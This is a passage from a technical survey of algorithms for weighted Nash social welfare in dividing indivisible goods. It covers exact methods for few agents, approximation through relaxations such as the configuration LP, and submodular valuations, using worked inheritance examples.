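| Below 0.57 | 4 |
| Between 0.57 and 0.71 | 3 |
| Between 0.71 and 0.86 | 2 |
| Above 0.86 | 1 |

She is due 2.91 coins, and MWNW gives her one. The midpoint $x = 1/2$, which reproduces Webster's method when goods are identical, gives her all four. A value of $x$ around 0.6 looks best here, but there is no particular reason to think it is right for other estates.

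With matroid-rank valuations, the guarantee needs two adjustments. The rule must first remove goods that add no value to their holder's bundle, because these goods may still make another agent envious. An agent's envy also counts only if the other person's goods would add value to the agent's own bundle, which again rules out Ann's complaint about Ben's five cars.

An algorithm can also find the harmonic optimum in polynomial time. For other valuations, the main advantage of the logarithm is that the scale on which people report their values doesn't affect the chosen allocation. This matters little when everyone values each wanted good at 1, so the harmonic rule is the better choice for these valuations.

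### Few agents and many goods

The two-heir method that lists possible utilities good by good can still find the exact optimum when goods differ in size, if it does no rounding. *Tractable Fragments of the Maximum Nash Welfare Problem* (Garg, Husić and colleagues, 2021) uses such a dynamic program, which builds its answer from the answers to smaller problems, for any fixed number of agents with unequal weights. The exact version is practical for a few agents whose values are small whole numbers.

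With Spliddit's 1,000 points per user, every utility is a whole number from 0 to 1,000, so the list of possible utility combinations has at most about a million entries for two users and about a billion for three. But if people can report values with many digits, the list may become too long, because each extra digit multiplies the number of possible utilities by ten.

In that case, Garg and colleagues merge nearby combinations instead of rounding each utility to a grid. For $m$ goods and a permitted error $\varepsilon$, they divide the positive numbers into intervals whose upper end is $\alpha = 1 + \varepsilon/(2m)$ times the lower end. If each agent's utility falls in the same interval under two combinations, the algorithm keeps only one of them.

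Suppose Ann and Ben, with weights 2 and 1, inherit five goods, including two similar cars. Ann values the cars at 400 and 403, and Ben values them at 300 and 302. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\alpha$ is 1.01.

1. The first car goes to Ann or to Ben, so the possible utilities are (400, 0) and (0, 300).
2. The second car also goes to either of them, which gives (803, 0), (400, 302), (403, 300) and (0, 602). Ann's 400 and 403 both lie in the interval from about 399.5 to 403.4, and Ben's 302 and 300 both lie in the one from about 299.3 to 302.3. The algorithm keeps (400, 302), drops (403, 300) and goes on to the third good with three entries.

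The errors compound as they do with the grid, so after $m$ rounds the weighted geometric mean has fallen by a factor of at most $\alpha^m \le 1 + \varepsilon$. Each agent has about $(2m/\varepsilon)\ln U$ intervals, where $U$ is the largest possible utility, so the list can hold roughly $((2m/\varepsilon)\ln U)^n$ entries. For fixed $n$, the running time is therefore polynomial in the input size and $1/\varepsilon$.

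The maximum size of the list grows quickly with the number of heirs. For 50 goods, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and utilities up to 20,000, there are about 9,900 intervals. With two heirs, the list has at most about 100 million entries, which a computer can handle. Checking every division would mean going through $2^{50}$, or about a thousand trillion. With four heirs, the limit on the list is about $10^{16}$ entries.

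Garg and colleagues also find two cases that remain easy to solve for any number of agents with unequal weights. In one, all agents assign the same value to any given good, and the goods have only a small number $k$ of distinct values. Only the number of goods of each value matters, so the algorithm has at most $(m+1)^k$ different collections to consider as it assigns goods to one agent at a time.

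In the other case, each agent wants at most two goods. After settling the forced choices, the algorithm turns the problem into finding the best matching, a set of links in a network in which no two links share a point. A link between an agent and a good means the agent gets that good, and a link between two goods means both go to the one agent who wants them both. Efficient methods exist for finding such a matching. If agents can want three goods, maximising the product is NP-hard even with equal weights and additive valuations.

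### Goods of only two sizes

Suppose every good is worth either 1 or a larger number $s$ to each agent, and weights are equal. Ann and Ben agree that two goods are worth $s$ and three are worth 1. If each gets one large good, the product of their totals is at most $(s+1)(s+2)$. If one gets both large goods and the other gets all the small ones, the product is $2s \times 3$. For $s = 3$, the first division has the larger product, 20 compared with 18. For $s = 3/2$, the second does, 9 compared with 8.75, because it makes the two totals equal.

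Whether an algorithm can resolve such choices efficiently depends on the denominator $q$ when $s = p/q$ is in lowest terms. Akrami and colleagues prove that finding the optimum takes polynomial time when $q$ is 1 or 2 and is NP-hard when $q$ is 3 or more. For example, the problem is easy when goods are worth 1 or 3/2 but hard when they are worth 1 or 4/3.

When $s$ is a whole number, the algorithm first spreads the large goods as evenly as possible among agents who consider them large. It then gives each small good to whoever has least, and finally tries moving large goods from the richest agent to the poorest, even if the poorest considers them small. When $s$ is a half-integer, the algorithm must also decide which agents get an odd number of large goods, which it can do by solving a matching problem. When $q \ge 3$, this choice can encode the problem of grouping items into sets of $q$,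 which is NP-hard.

Even in the hard cases, approximation works well. An algorithm that Akrami and colleagues published in 2021 has an approximation factor of at most 1.0345 for every pair of positive values. If zero is allowed as a third value, no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve a factor below $\sqrt{8/7} \approx 1.069$ unless P = NP.

### When each good outweighs all lesser ones

In August 2026, *Easier, but Not Easy* showed that finding the best allocation stays hard even under lexicographic valuations, in which each good is worth more than all lower-ranked goods together. These valuations remove most of the trade-offs between one large good and several small ones that might seem to make the problem hard.

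Suppose Ann and Ben have equal weights and agree on the ranking of three goods:

| | Villa | Car | Piano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 100 | 10 | 9 |
| Ben | 100 | 11 | 1 |

If there were only the villa and the car, Ann would get the villa, since $100 \times 11$ is more than $10 \times 100$. When the piano is added, Ben gets the villa and Ann gets the car and the piano, for a product of $19 \times 100 = 1{,}900$. If Ann kept the villa, the product would be at most 1,200. Adding the least valuable good thus changes who gets the most valuable one, so an algorithm cannot simply assign the most valuable goods first.

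The exact algorithms in *Easier, but Not Easy* assign the goods in order of priority and explore several recipients for each. They drop a recipient whenever another agent would be a better choice regardless of how the remaining goods are assigned. If two branches of the search give a good to different agents, some later choices available in one branch are ruled out in the other. These restrictions keep the search polynomial for a fixed number of agents. With unequal weights, the algorithms also need a way to compare weighted products exactly.

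| Lexicographic valuations | Fixed number of agents | Any number: factor reached | Any number: what is NP-hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Exact solution in polynomial time is an open problem | $\sqrt 2 + \varepsilon \approx 1.414$ | A factor below about 1.0004 |
| Everyone has the same ranking | Exact solution in polynomial time | $1 + \varepsilon$ with equal weights | The exact optimum |
| Each good is worth at least twice the next | Exact solution in polynomial time | $\sqrt 2 + \varepsilon \approx 1.414$ | A factor below about 1.0004 |

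The factor of 1.414 holds for any weights and improves slightly on the 1.445 for general additive valuations. Both algorithms start from a linear program called the configuration LP. For lexicographic valuations, its optimum can exceed the welfare of the best actual allocation by a factor of exactly $\sqrt 2$, so getting below 1.414 would require a different starting point.

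## Approximating the optimum when values add up

Most approximation algorithms start from a relaxation, an easier problem that allows fractional solutions. Every allocation of whole goods is also a solution of the relaxation, so the fractional optimum is at least as high as the true one. The algorithm solves the relaxation, rounds the answer to whole goods, and compares the result with the fractional optimum. The integrality gap is the worst ratio between the fractional optimum and the true one, and no factor proved in this way can be smaller than the gap. Here the weights sum to 1, and factors again refer to the weighted geometric mean.

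### Why splitting the goods is not enough

The obvious relaxation is the Eisenberg-Gale program, which treats every good as divisible. A lecture by László Végh at ICERM, a mathematics institute at Brown University, gives an example in which the program's optimum can be too high to be a useful bound. There are $n$ goods and $n$ agents with equal weights, and every agent values the same good at $M$ and each of the others at 1. In the best allocation of whole goods, each agent gets one good, so the geometric mean of their values is $M^{1/n}$. If the goods can be split, each agent gets $1/n$ of every good, which is worth $(M+n-1)/n$.

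With ten agents and a large good worth a million, the true optimum is about 4 and the fractional optimum is about 100,000. The ratio grows without limit as $M$ grows, because the fractional solution gives every agent a tenth of the large good, which only one agent can have. A useful relaxation has to limit how much agents benefit from small fractions of very valuable goods.

### Markets with a spending cap

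Richard Cole and Vasilis Gkatzelis found the first remedy for equal weights in 2015. They used the market in which each agent has a budget of 1, but capped total spending on each good at 1. In Végh's example, the small goods cost 1 each. The large good costs $M$, since it must offer the same value for money, so the agents can buy only $1/M$ of it before reaching the cap.

A convex program describes this market. If agent $i$ spends $b_{ig}$ on good $g$, and $q_g \le 1$ is the total spending on $g$, the program maximises

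$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(\sum_{i,g} b_{ig} \ln v_i(g) - \sum_g q_g \ln q_g\Big).$$

If each agent in a real allocation divides the budget among their goods in proportion to the goods' values, the formula gives exactly the logarithm of the geometric mean. In Végh's example, agents spend 1 on every good, so the second sum is zero and the optimum is $\frac{1}{n}\ln M$, which is the true value.

To avoid splitting goods between agents, the algorithm rearranges the purchases until the network linking agents to the goods they buy has no cycles, and then matches agents with goods. Cole and Gkatzelis proved an approximation factor of $2e^{1/e} \approx 2.889$ for this method, and later reduced it to 2 with five co-authors.

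*Nash Social Welfare, Matrix Permanent, and Stable Polynomials* (Anari and colleagues, 2016) reached a factor of $e \approx 2.718$ by a different method. Suppose each good goes to a random agent, with probabilities equal to the fractions in a relaxed solution. The product of the agents' utilities expands into a sum of terms, each with one good per agent. Any term that uses the same good for two agents is zero, because only one of them can have it. The theory of stable polynomials gives a lower bound on the expected total of the remaining terms. *Approximation Algorithms for the Weighted Nash Social Welfare* later showed that this relaxation and the spending-capped market have the same optimum.

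Siddharth Barman, Sanath Kumar Krishnamurthy and Rohit Vaish lowered the factor to $e^{1/e} \approx 1.445$ in *Finding Fair and Efficient Allocations*. They look for prices and an allocation of whole goods in which each agent holds only goods that give them the most value per unit of price. Each agent's utility is then a constant times the price of their bundle, and no other bundle gives them more value for its price. Replacing every agent's values with the prices therefore makes the agents identical and can only raise the optimum relative to this allocation. If the bundles are also envy-free up to one good (EF1) at these prices, the allocation achieves at least $e^{-1/e}$ of the best geometric mean, because every EF1 allocation among identical agents does.

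### What changes when weights differ

Using an equal-weight algorithm when the weights differ can give an arbitrarily bad result. *Approximating Nash Social Welfare under Rado Valuations* (Garg, Husić and Végh, 2020) gives an example with two agents and two goods. Suppose Ann has weight 2/3 and values a house at 1,000,000 and a lamp at 1. Ben has weight 1/3 and values the house at 1,000,001 and the lamp at 1. With equal weights, Ben gets the house and Ann gets the lamp, because Ben values the house slightly more. With the true weights, that allocation scores about $1{,}000{,}001^{1/3} \approx 100$, while giving Ann the house and Ben the lamp scores $1{,}000{,}000^{2/3} = 10{,}000$.

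Both allocations satisfy WEF1, because each heir has only one good. So when agents have unequal weights, fairness up to one good no longer guarantees a product close to the optimum, and the last step of the argument by Barman and his co-authors fails. Kalai's trick of replacing Ann with two copies does not help either, because the copies would have to share one house.

The spending cap also stops working when budgets differ. When everyone's budget is 1, nobody can afford the whole of a good that costs more than 1, so one cap suits everybody. Suppose instead that Ann's budget is 10 and Ben's is 1. A good that costs 5 is then too expensive for Ben to buy whole, but Ann can afford it. If there were only a few goods, a cap of 1 per good would prevent Ann from spending her whole budget. A cap of 10 would let Ben spend his whole budget on a tenth of a house, which is the problem the cap is meant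 to prevent.

Several algorithms nevertheless guaranteed an approximation factor for unequal weights. Garg and colleagues distributed goods through repeated matchings and obtained a factor on the order of the number of agents $n$, the first that did not depend on the number of goods. Garg, Husić and Végh kept $n$ important goods whole and allowed the rest to be divided. Their factor is $16\gamma$ for any $\gamma \geq 2$ such that the largest weight is at most $\gamma - 1$ times the smallest. In 2023, a local-search algorithm reached a factor on the order of $n$ times the largest weight.

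Brown and co-authors' factor in *Approximation Algorithms for the Weighted Nash Social Welfare* is about $5e^{2D}$, where

$$D = \ln n + \sum_i w_i \ln w_i$$

is the relative entropy between the actual weights and equal ones. It is zero when all weights are equal. For 100 agents, one with half the total weight and the others with equal shares of the rest, $D$ is about 1.61.

| Algorithm, for 100 agents | Equal weights | One agent has half the weight |
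|---|---|---|
| Repeated matchings | order of 100 | order of 100 |
| Important goods kept whole | 32 | 1,600 |
| Local search | a constant | order of 50 |
| Brown and co-authors | 5 | 126 |

Brown and co-authors use two programs based on the share of each agent's budget that goes to each good. The first measures spending in money and is convex, but its solutions are hard to round. The second, which measures spending in shares of budgets, is easy to round, but standard methods cannot find its optimum because it is not convex. Their algorithm solves the first program and uses the second to guide the rounding. The two objectives can differ by as much as $D$, and the algorithm loses this amount twice.

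With equal weights, both programs reduce to the spending-capped market. The guarantee weakens as the weights become more unequal. If one of the 100 agents had 99% of the weight, the factor would be about 41,000, much worse than for the older methods.

### Lotteries over whole bundles

Feng and Li (2025), in *A Note on Approximating Weighted Nash Social Welfare with Additive Valuations*, removed the dependence on the weights. Their algorithm has a factor of $e^{1/e} + \varepsilon \approx 1.445$ for any weights, the same as the best factor then known for equal ones. It starts from the configuration LP, a linear program that gives each agent a lottery over whole bundles. If $y_{i,S}$ is the probability that agent $i$ receives bundle $S$, the program is

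$$\begin{aligned}\text{maximise}\quad & \sum_{i,S} w_i\, y_{i,S} \ln u_i(S)\\ \text{subject to}\quad & \sum_S y_{i,S} = 1 \ \text{ for every agent } i,\\ & \sum_i \sum_{S \ni g} y_{i,S} \le 1 \ \text{ for every good } g, \qquad y_{i,S} \ge 0.\end{aligned}$$

In a real allocation, each agent has one bundle with probability 1. The objective is then the logarithm of weighted Nash welfare.

The Eisenberg-Gale program takes the logarithm of an agent's average value, while the configuration LP takes the average of the logarithms. If a good is worth a million to an agent, a tenth of it scores $\ln 100{,}000 \approx 11.5$ in the Eisenberg-Gale program, but a 10% chance of getting it contributes only $0.1 \times \ln 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 1.4$ in the configuration LP. In Végh's example, the configuration LP can't give any agent a chance of an empty bundle, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.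 There are as many goods as agents, so every bundle must contain exactly one good, and the LP's optimum equals the true optimum.

The configuration LP can still overestimate the optimum because it limits how often agents use each good on average, but does not require the bundles drawn from their lotteries to be compatible.

### Solving the program

With thirty goods, the program has more than a billion variables for each agent. Feng and Li therefore start with its dual, which has a price $\alpha_g \ge 0$ for each good and a number $\beta_i$ for each agent. The dual minimises the sum of all these numbers, subject to

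$$\beta_i + \sum_{g \in S} \alpha_g \ge w_i \ln u_i(S) \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and bundle } S.$$

The program now has few variables but a huge number of constraints. The ellipsoid method can handle it without listing them all. The method keeps an ellipsoid that contains any possible solution, finds a constraint that the centre violates, and uses that constraint to shrink the ellipsoid.

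A violated constraint corresponds to a bundle that is cheap for its value. Finding one is a version of the knapsack problem, in which one looks for the cheapest set of items that reaches a given total value. Feng and Li solve it approximately:

1. Try every agent, and try every good as the most valuable one in the bundle. Let $v$ be that good's value to the agent, and leave out all goods worth more than $v$.
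2. Round the values of the remaining goods down to multiples of $\varepsilon v/(2m)$, where $m$ is the number of goods. A bundle loses at most $\varepsilon v/2$ in total, which is a small fraction of its value because it contains a good worth $v$.
3. For each possible total of the rounded values, use dynamic programming to find the cheapest bundle that reaches it. There are only about $m^2/\varepsilon$ totals to try.

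The ellipsoid method stops after a polynomial number of steps, so it uses only a polynomial number of bundles. Feng and Li then solve the configuration LP with those bundles alone. This lowers the objective by at most $\ln(1+\varepsilon)$, so the weighted geometric mean falls by a factor of at most $1+\varepsilon$.

### From fractions to whole goods

Feng and Li turn the lotteries into an allocation using a method that David Shmoys and Éva Tardos published in 1993 for assigning jobs to machines. It uses only the probability $x_{ig}$ that each agent $i$ gets each good $g$, and ignores which goods were together in a bundle.

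Suppose Ann and Ben have equal weights and agree on the values of five goods: a car worth 40, a clock worth 4, a lamp worth 3, a rug worth 2 and a vase worth 1. The best division gives one of them the car and the other everything else, for a geometric mean of $\sqrt{40 \times 10} = 20$. One optimal solution of the configuration LP gives each heir the car with probability 1/2 and the other four goods with probability 1/2. The rounding then proceeds as follows:

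1. Each heir has half of every good. Sort these fractions by falling value and cut them into groups that each contain one unit in total. The first group has half the car and half the clock, the second has half the lamp and half the rug, and the last has only half the vase.
2. Match the goods to the groups at random, so that each good goes to a group with a probability equal to its fraction in that group. Each full group receives exactly one good, and the last group of each agent receives at most one.
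3. Give each agent the goods that went to that agent's groups.

Ann therefore gets either the car or the clock, and either the lamp or the rug, while Ben gets the other good from each pair. One of them also gets the vase. For example, a coin toss may decide who gets the car and rug and who gets the clock, lamp and vase. The utilities are then 42 and 8, with a geometric mean of about 18.3.

The fractional matching is a mixture of polynomially many whole matchings, so instead of picking one at random, the algorithm can check each of them and choose the best, which does at least as well as the average.

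### Comparing an agent with copies of itself

The groups limit how unlucky an agent can be. If Ben might receive either of two bundles, the first is worth at least as much to him as the second without its most valuable good. This is because the groups are in order of decreasing value, so the first bundle's good from group one is worth at least as much as the second bundle's good from group two. The same is true for groups two and three, and so on.

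Feng and Li imagine many copies of Ben, all with equal weights, and give each copy one of his possible bundles, so that the number of copies with each bundle is proportional to its probability. By the comparison above, this allocation is EF1. The configuration LP divides the same goods among the same copies differently. In the example, which needs only two copies, rounding gives one copy the car and the rug and the other the clock, the lamp and the vase. The LP gives one copy the car and the other the rest.

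The theorem about EF1 allocations among identical agents therefore applies. Rounding lowers the expected logarithm of Ben's utility by at most $1/e$ compared with his lottery in the LP:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ln u_i(A_i)] \ge \sum_S y_{i,S} \ln u_i(S) - \frac{1}{e}.$$

The envy in this argument is between copies of Ben, so the result does not limit his envy towards Ann.

The inequality holds for each agent separately, so multiplying it by $w_i$ and summing over all agents bounds the total loss by $\sum_i w_i/e = 1/e$, however unequal the weights are. The weights affect the solution of the LP, but the rounding method does not use them. Since the average of the geometric mean is at least the exponential of its average logarithm, the approximation factor is $e^{1/e}$, apart from the small error in solving the LP. In the example with 100 agents, one of whom has half the weight, the guarantee improves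 from 126 to 1.445.

### Where 1.445 comes from

In the worst case, the LP gives an agent one very valuable good with probability $1-q$ and a bundle of many tiny goods with probability $q$. If the agent's expected value from the tiny goods is $s$, the bundle must be worth $s/q$.

Rounding breaks up that bundle. Nearly all the tiny goods are in groups of their own, so the agent gets about $s$ worth of them whether or not the large good arrives. When it does, they add almost nothing. When it does not, the agent has $s$ instead of $s/q$. The expected loss in the logarithm is

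$$q\Big(\ln\frac{s}{q} - \ln s\Big) = -q \ln q.$$

The derivative is $-\ln q - 1$, so the loss is greatest at $q = 1/e \approx 0.37$, where it equals $1/e$.

| Probability $q$ of no large good | Loss $-q\ln q$ | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.230 | 1.26 |
| 0.37 | 0.368 | 1.445 |
| 0.7 | 0.250 | 1.28 |
| 0.9 | 0.095 | 1.10 |

If $q$ is small, the agent rarely needs the tiny goods, and if $q$ is close to 1, the LP could not concentrate them much.

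A short proof by Feng and colleagues shows that no EF1 allocation among identical agents does worse. Let $\psi$ be the value of the poorest agent's bundle. By EF1, every other bundle is worth at most $\psi$ without its best good, so any excess over $\psi$ is at most the value of that good. The proof treats each agent's excess as one indivisible piece and makes the rest of the bundle divisible. Each agent then has a divisible part worth $\psi$, and nobody's utility has changed, but the optimum may have risen.

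In the new optimum, each agent has at most one solid piece, and the liquid brings the poorest agents up to a common level $h$. Agents whose piece is worth more than $h$ lose nothing in the EF1 allocation, because there they have liquid as well as the piece. Because the logarithm is concave, the loss among the other agents is greatest when each piece is worth either 0 or $h$. All the liquid then goes to the agents without a piece. If these agents are a fraction $q$ of all agents, then $h = \psi/q$. Each of them has only $\psi$ in the EF1 allocation, so the average loss is again $-q\ln q$.

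The worst case requires many small goods that are worth a lot together. Lexicographic valuations rule this out, so *Easier, but Not Easy* obtains the factor of $\sqrt2$ for the same algorithm. Two small goods of almost equal value are enough to reach that factor. Suppose the LP gives an agent both of them with probability $q$ and a large good otherwise. After rounding, the agent always gets the first small good when it doesn't get the large one. But if $q$ is at most 1/2, the agent may get the second only together with the large good, where it adds almost no value. The loss is $q \ln 2$, which is at most $\frac12 \ln 2 = \ln\sqrt2$.

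### Treating small goods as water

In April 2026, Feng and colleagues replaced the configuration LP with a much smaller program. In the worst case for rounding, only the most valuable unit of an agent's fractions needs to consist of indivisible goods, so their relaxation treats everything else as divisible.

In the example with five goods, Ben's most valuable unit is half the car and half the clock. These form two columns, each half a unit wide, with heights 40 and 4. His halves of the lamp, the rug and the vase are worth $(3+2+1)/2 = 3$, so he has three units of water. All of it flows onto the lower column, which rises by 6 to 10. Ben's score is the average logarithm of the heights, $\frac12\ln 40 + \frac12 \ln 10 = \ln 20$, which equals his value in the configuration LP. If all the goods were liquid, both columns would have height 25, which no real division can match for both heirs.

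In general, the water level $h$ is the solution of $\sum_g \min\{v_i(g), h\}\,x_{ig} = h$, and the score is

$$\ln h + \sum_{g:\, v_i(g) > h} x_{ig} \ln\frac{v_i(g)}{h}.$$

The level itself depends on the fractions, so the score is not linear in them. But for any fixed number $h$, the expression

$$\ln h - 1 + \frac{1}{h}\sum_g \min\{v_i(g), h\}\,x_{ig} + \sum_{g:\, v_i(g) > h} x_{ig} \ln\frac{v_i(g)}{h}$$

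is linear in the fractions and never lower than the score, and it equals the score when $h$ is the true water level. A linear program can therefore represent the score as a variable that may not exceed any of these expressions. It is enough to include levels that are a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ apart, which raises the score by less than $\ln(1+\varepsilon)$.

For four heirs who each divide 1,000 points among thirty goods, the configuration LP has more than four billion variables. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the new program has 120 fractions and four scores in total, with about 700 such constraints per heir, so an ordinary solver can handle it without the dual or the ellipsoid method. The same rounding method achieves the same factor of $e^{1/e}$, apart from the error $\varepsilon$.

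With equal weights, the new program has the same optimum as the spending-capped market. A good is then above the water level exactly when its price is above the cap, and this is the same for every agent who buys it. With unequal weights, a good may be above one agent's water level and below another's, so no single cap can replace the separate levels.

### A small improvement for equal weights

Viswanathan published a tiny improvement on $e^{1/e}$, about 1.445, in July 2026. The proof starts from the fact that Feng and Li's method loses the full $1/e$ only for agents close to the worst case, who receive large goods with a total probability of about $1 - 1/e$, or 63%. If a constant fraction of agents are far from this case, the usual rounding already does slightly better than 1.445. If many goods are large for some agents and small for others, shifting fractions of these goods towards the agents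 for whom they are large improves the result.

In the remaining case, nearly all agents are close to the worst case, and they mostly agree on which goods are large. The usual rounding then leaves about 63% of the small goods' value with agents who have a large good and hardly benefit from the small ones. Viswanathan's algorithm assigns the large goods first and then moves small goods from agents who got a large good to agents who did not. The draws are negatively correlated, so when one agent gets no large good, others are more likely to have one and to have small goods to spare.

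A few agents may still disagree about which goods are large, and removing them from the problem could leave someone with zero utility. The algorithm therefore assigns the large goods only until most agents have either almost a full unit of large goods or almost none. It then moves small goods in proportion.

With unequal weights, no method that measures its loss against the configuration LP can achieve such an improvement. *Nash Social Welfare with Submodular Valuations* (Bei, Feng and colleagues, 2025) gives instances in which the LP's optimum exceeds the true one by a factor arbitrarily close to $e^{1/e}$. In one version, 100 heavy agents share nearly all the weight equally, and they all want the same 63 enormously valuable goods. Each heavy agent also has a separate neighbourhood of 63 light agents, whose weights are almost zero, and 100 small goods. Each small good is worth 1 to everyone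 in its neighbourhood and nothing to anyone else.

In a real allocation, every light agent needs a small good, or the product would be zero. That leaves at most 37 small goods for each heavy agent. The best allocation gives 63 heavy agents a large good each and leaves the other 37 with a utility of 37 each.

In the LP, each heavy agent can have a large good with probability 0.63 and all 100 small goods with probability 0.37. On average, 63 small goods are left over in each neighbourhood, one for every light agent. The light agents thus always have a good, even though the heavy agent sometimes takes all of them. Ignoring the light agents' tiny weights, the LP's optimum is higher by a factor of

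$$\Big(\frac{100}{37}\Big)^{0.37} \approx 1.445.$$

This construction depends on unequal weights. The light agents have a utility of 1 in both solutions, but their weights are almost zero, so they barely dilute the difference. They make up 6,300 of the 6,400 agents, so with equal weights the geometric means of the same two solutions would differ by only about 0.6%. Viswanathan's second phase would not help the heavy agents, because when one of them gets a large good, the small goods that become available have no value to heavy agents in other neighbourhoods.

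The results of Viswanathan and of Bei and colleagues prove that the configuration LP has a larger gap for unequal weights than for equal ones, but not that unequal weights make the problem itself harder to approximate. The strongest known lower bound on the approximation factor is 1.076 for both equal and unequal weights. In the construction with heavy and light agents, the best allocation is easy to find, but the LP overestimates its value. An algorithm based on another relaxation might therefore achieve a factor better than 1.445 for all weights.

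For equal weights, the configuration LP may still allow a much larger improvement than Viswanathan's, because its largest known integrality gap is only $2^{1/4} \approx 1.189$, on a four-agent instance from Bei and colleagues.

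## Approximating the optimum when goods substitute for each other

The factor of 1.445 holds for any weights, but only when the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its goods. A second car is usually worth less to a family than its first, so adding the two values overestimates what the family gets. Constant factors exist for such goods too, but for the most general valuations the known factors grow as the weights become more unequal. The weights again sum to 1, and factors refer to the weighted geometric mean.

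### Submodular, XOS and subadditive valuations

In all three classes, an extra good never lowers the value of a bundle. For submodular valuations, such as the family's for cars, a good never adds more to a larger bundle than to a smaller one. Formally, for $S \subseteq T$ and a good $g$ outside $T$,

$$u(S \cup \{g\}) - u(S) \ge u(T \cup \{g\}) - u(T).$$

A valuation is XOS if it is the maximum of several additive valuations, called clauses. Suppose Ben has time for one holiday, either camping or skiing. A tent and a stove are worth 2 each for camping, and a pair of skis is worth 3 for skiing. His value for a bundle is the value of the better holiday. The stove adds nothing if he has only the skis, but it adds 1 if he also has the tent, because camping is then worth 4 and skiing 3. His valuation is not submodular, because the stove adds more to the larger bundle.

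A valuation is subadditive if two bundles together are never worth more than the sum of their separate values:

$$u(S \cup T) \le u(S) + u(T).$$

Suppose Ben values chairs at what it would cost to replace them, and the shop sells them only in pairs, at \$100 a pair. One or two chairs are then worth \$100 to him, and three are worth \$200. This valuation is not XOS, because a clause that valued all three chairs at \$200 would value at least two of them together at \$133 or more, which is above their actual value of \$100.

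Every additive valuation is submodular, every submodular one is XOS, and every XOS one is subadditive. A valuation that assigns a pair of shoes more than the sum of the left and right shoes' separate values is in none of these classes.

### Asking about values

Algorithms query agents about their values because there are too many bundles for an agent to list a value for each. In a value query, the algorithm names a bundle and the agent replies with its value for that bundle. In a demand query, the algorithm sets a price for each good and the agent replies with a bundle whose value exceeds its price by as much as possible. If the skis cost 2 and the tent and stove cost 1 each, Ben chooses the tent and stove, which leave him a surplus of 2 instead of 1.

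A demand query gives an algorithm more information than a value query but requires more work from the agent, who may have to compare many bundles. Value queries are enough for good approximations with submodular valuations. For XOS valuations, *Santa Claus and Weighted Nash Social Welfare with Subadditive Valuations* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that approximating the optimum within a factor of $n^{0.99}$ takes exponentially many value queries, even when all $n$ agents have equal weights.

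### Matching, local search and rematching

For submodular valuations with any weights, Garg, Kulkarni and Kulkarni use repeated matchings to achieve a factor on the order of $n \ln n$. For equal weights, Wenzheng Li and Jan Vondrák found the first constant factor, 380, in *A constant-factor approximation algorithm for Nash Social Welfare with submodular valuations* (2021). *Approximating Nash Social Welfare by Matching and Local Search* (Garg, Husić and colleagues, 2022) lowered this factor to $4 + \varepsilon$ with a much simpler algorithm.

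Suppose Ann and Ben have equal weights and inherit four goods, including a villa and a flat. Each needs only one home, so the villa and the flat together are worth no more than the villa alone. The other two goods add their full value to any bundle.

| | Villa | Flat | Boat | Piano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 100 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Ben | 80 | 50 | 0 | 10 |

1. Give each agent one good so that the weighted product is as large as possible. Ann gets the villa and Ben the flat, since $100 \times 50 = 5{,}000$ is more than $60 \times 80 = 4{,}800$.
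2. Set those goods aside and give all the others to one agent. Then move single goods between agents as long as a move raises the weighted product by more than a tiny percentage. For this step, each agent's utility includes a head start equal to the value of that agent's favourite remaining good, which is 60 for Ann and 10 for Ben. If Ann begins with the boat and the piano, moving the piano to Ben doubles his figure and costs her nothing.
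3. Match the goods from the first step again, taking into account what each agent now has. If Ann keeps the villa, the product is $160 \times 60 = 9{,}600$. If she takes the flat instead, it is $120 \times 90 = 10{,}800$, so the two swap homes.

A search that moves one good at a time can get stuck when goods are large, as when Ann and Ben needed to swap a car and a piano. The two matchings handle the largest goods. The head start ensures that nobody's figure is zero and that no remaining good can more than double an agent's figure. Garg and his co-authors prove that the final allocation is at least as good as one in which each agent keeps only the best of three things: the bundle from the local search, the agent's favourite good among those left after the first matching, or the best good from the first matching that the agent has in an optimal allocation.

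With unequal weights, the factor is $e(\omega + 2 + \varepsilon)$, where $\omega$ is the largest weight divided by the average weight. For 100 agents, one of whom has half the total weight, $\omega$ is 50 and the factor is about 141. A refinement that Garg and colleagues credit to Bento Natura reduces this to about 41, but the factor still grows as the weights become more unequal.

The algorithm does badly on a simple instance. One agent has 99% of the weight, and 99 light agents share the rest. There are 100 paintings, each worth 1 to the heavy agent and 2 to every light agent. There are also 99 prints, each worth 1 to every light agent and nothing to the heavy one. The first step gives everyone a painting. The last step can exchange the paintings but still gives each agent exactly one, so the heavy agent gets a utility of 1. If the heavy agent had all the paintings and each light agent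 had a print, the weighted geometric mean of the utilities would be $100^{0.99} \approx 95$, compared with about 1 for the algorithm's allocation. With equal weights, the algorithm's allocation would be better.

### A constant factor for any weights

Feng and Li introduced the configuration LP for additive valuations and left open whether it could give a constant-factor approximation for submodular ones. Feng, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that it can in *Constant Approximation for Weighted Nash Social Welfare with Submodular Valuations*, with a factor of $233 + \varepsilon$ for any weights.

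The LP is harder to solve when valuations are submodular. The method repeatedly searches for a bundle with high value relative to its price, and this search can guarantee only a fraction $1 - 1/e$, about 63%, of the maximum value available within a given budget. The solution may therefore fall short of the LP's optimum by a factor of $e/(e-1) \approx 1.58$.

For the rounding, Feng and colleagues label the most valuable good in each of an agent's possible bundles as large and the others as small. In the earlier example of an estate with a car, a clock, a lamp, a rug and a vase, each heir had a 50% chance of the car alone and a 50% chance of the other four goods, so the large goods are the car and the clock. Since every bundle has one large good, each agent's chances of large goods add up to 1, and a random matching can give each agent exactly one of them with those probabilities.

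The algorithm assigns the small goods by shifting probability between two at a time. Suppose Ben has a 30% chance of getting a lamp and a 60% chance of getting a rug. With probability 2/3, his chance of getting the lamp drops to zero and his chance of getting the rug rises to 90%. Otherwise, his chance of getting the rug drops to zero and his chance of getting the lamp rises to 90%. On average both chances stay the same, but when Ben loses one good he becomes more likely to get the other, so the total value of his small goods is unlikely to fall far below its average. Avoiding very low utilities is important because the objective is logarithmic and they reduce it sharply.

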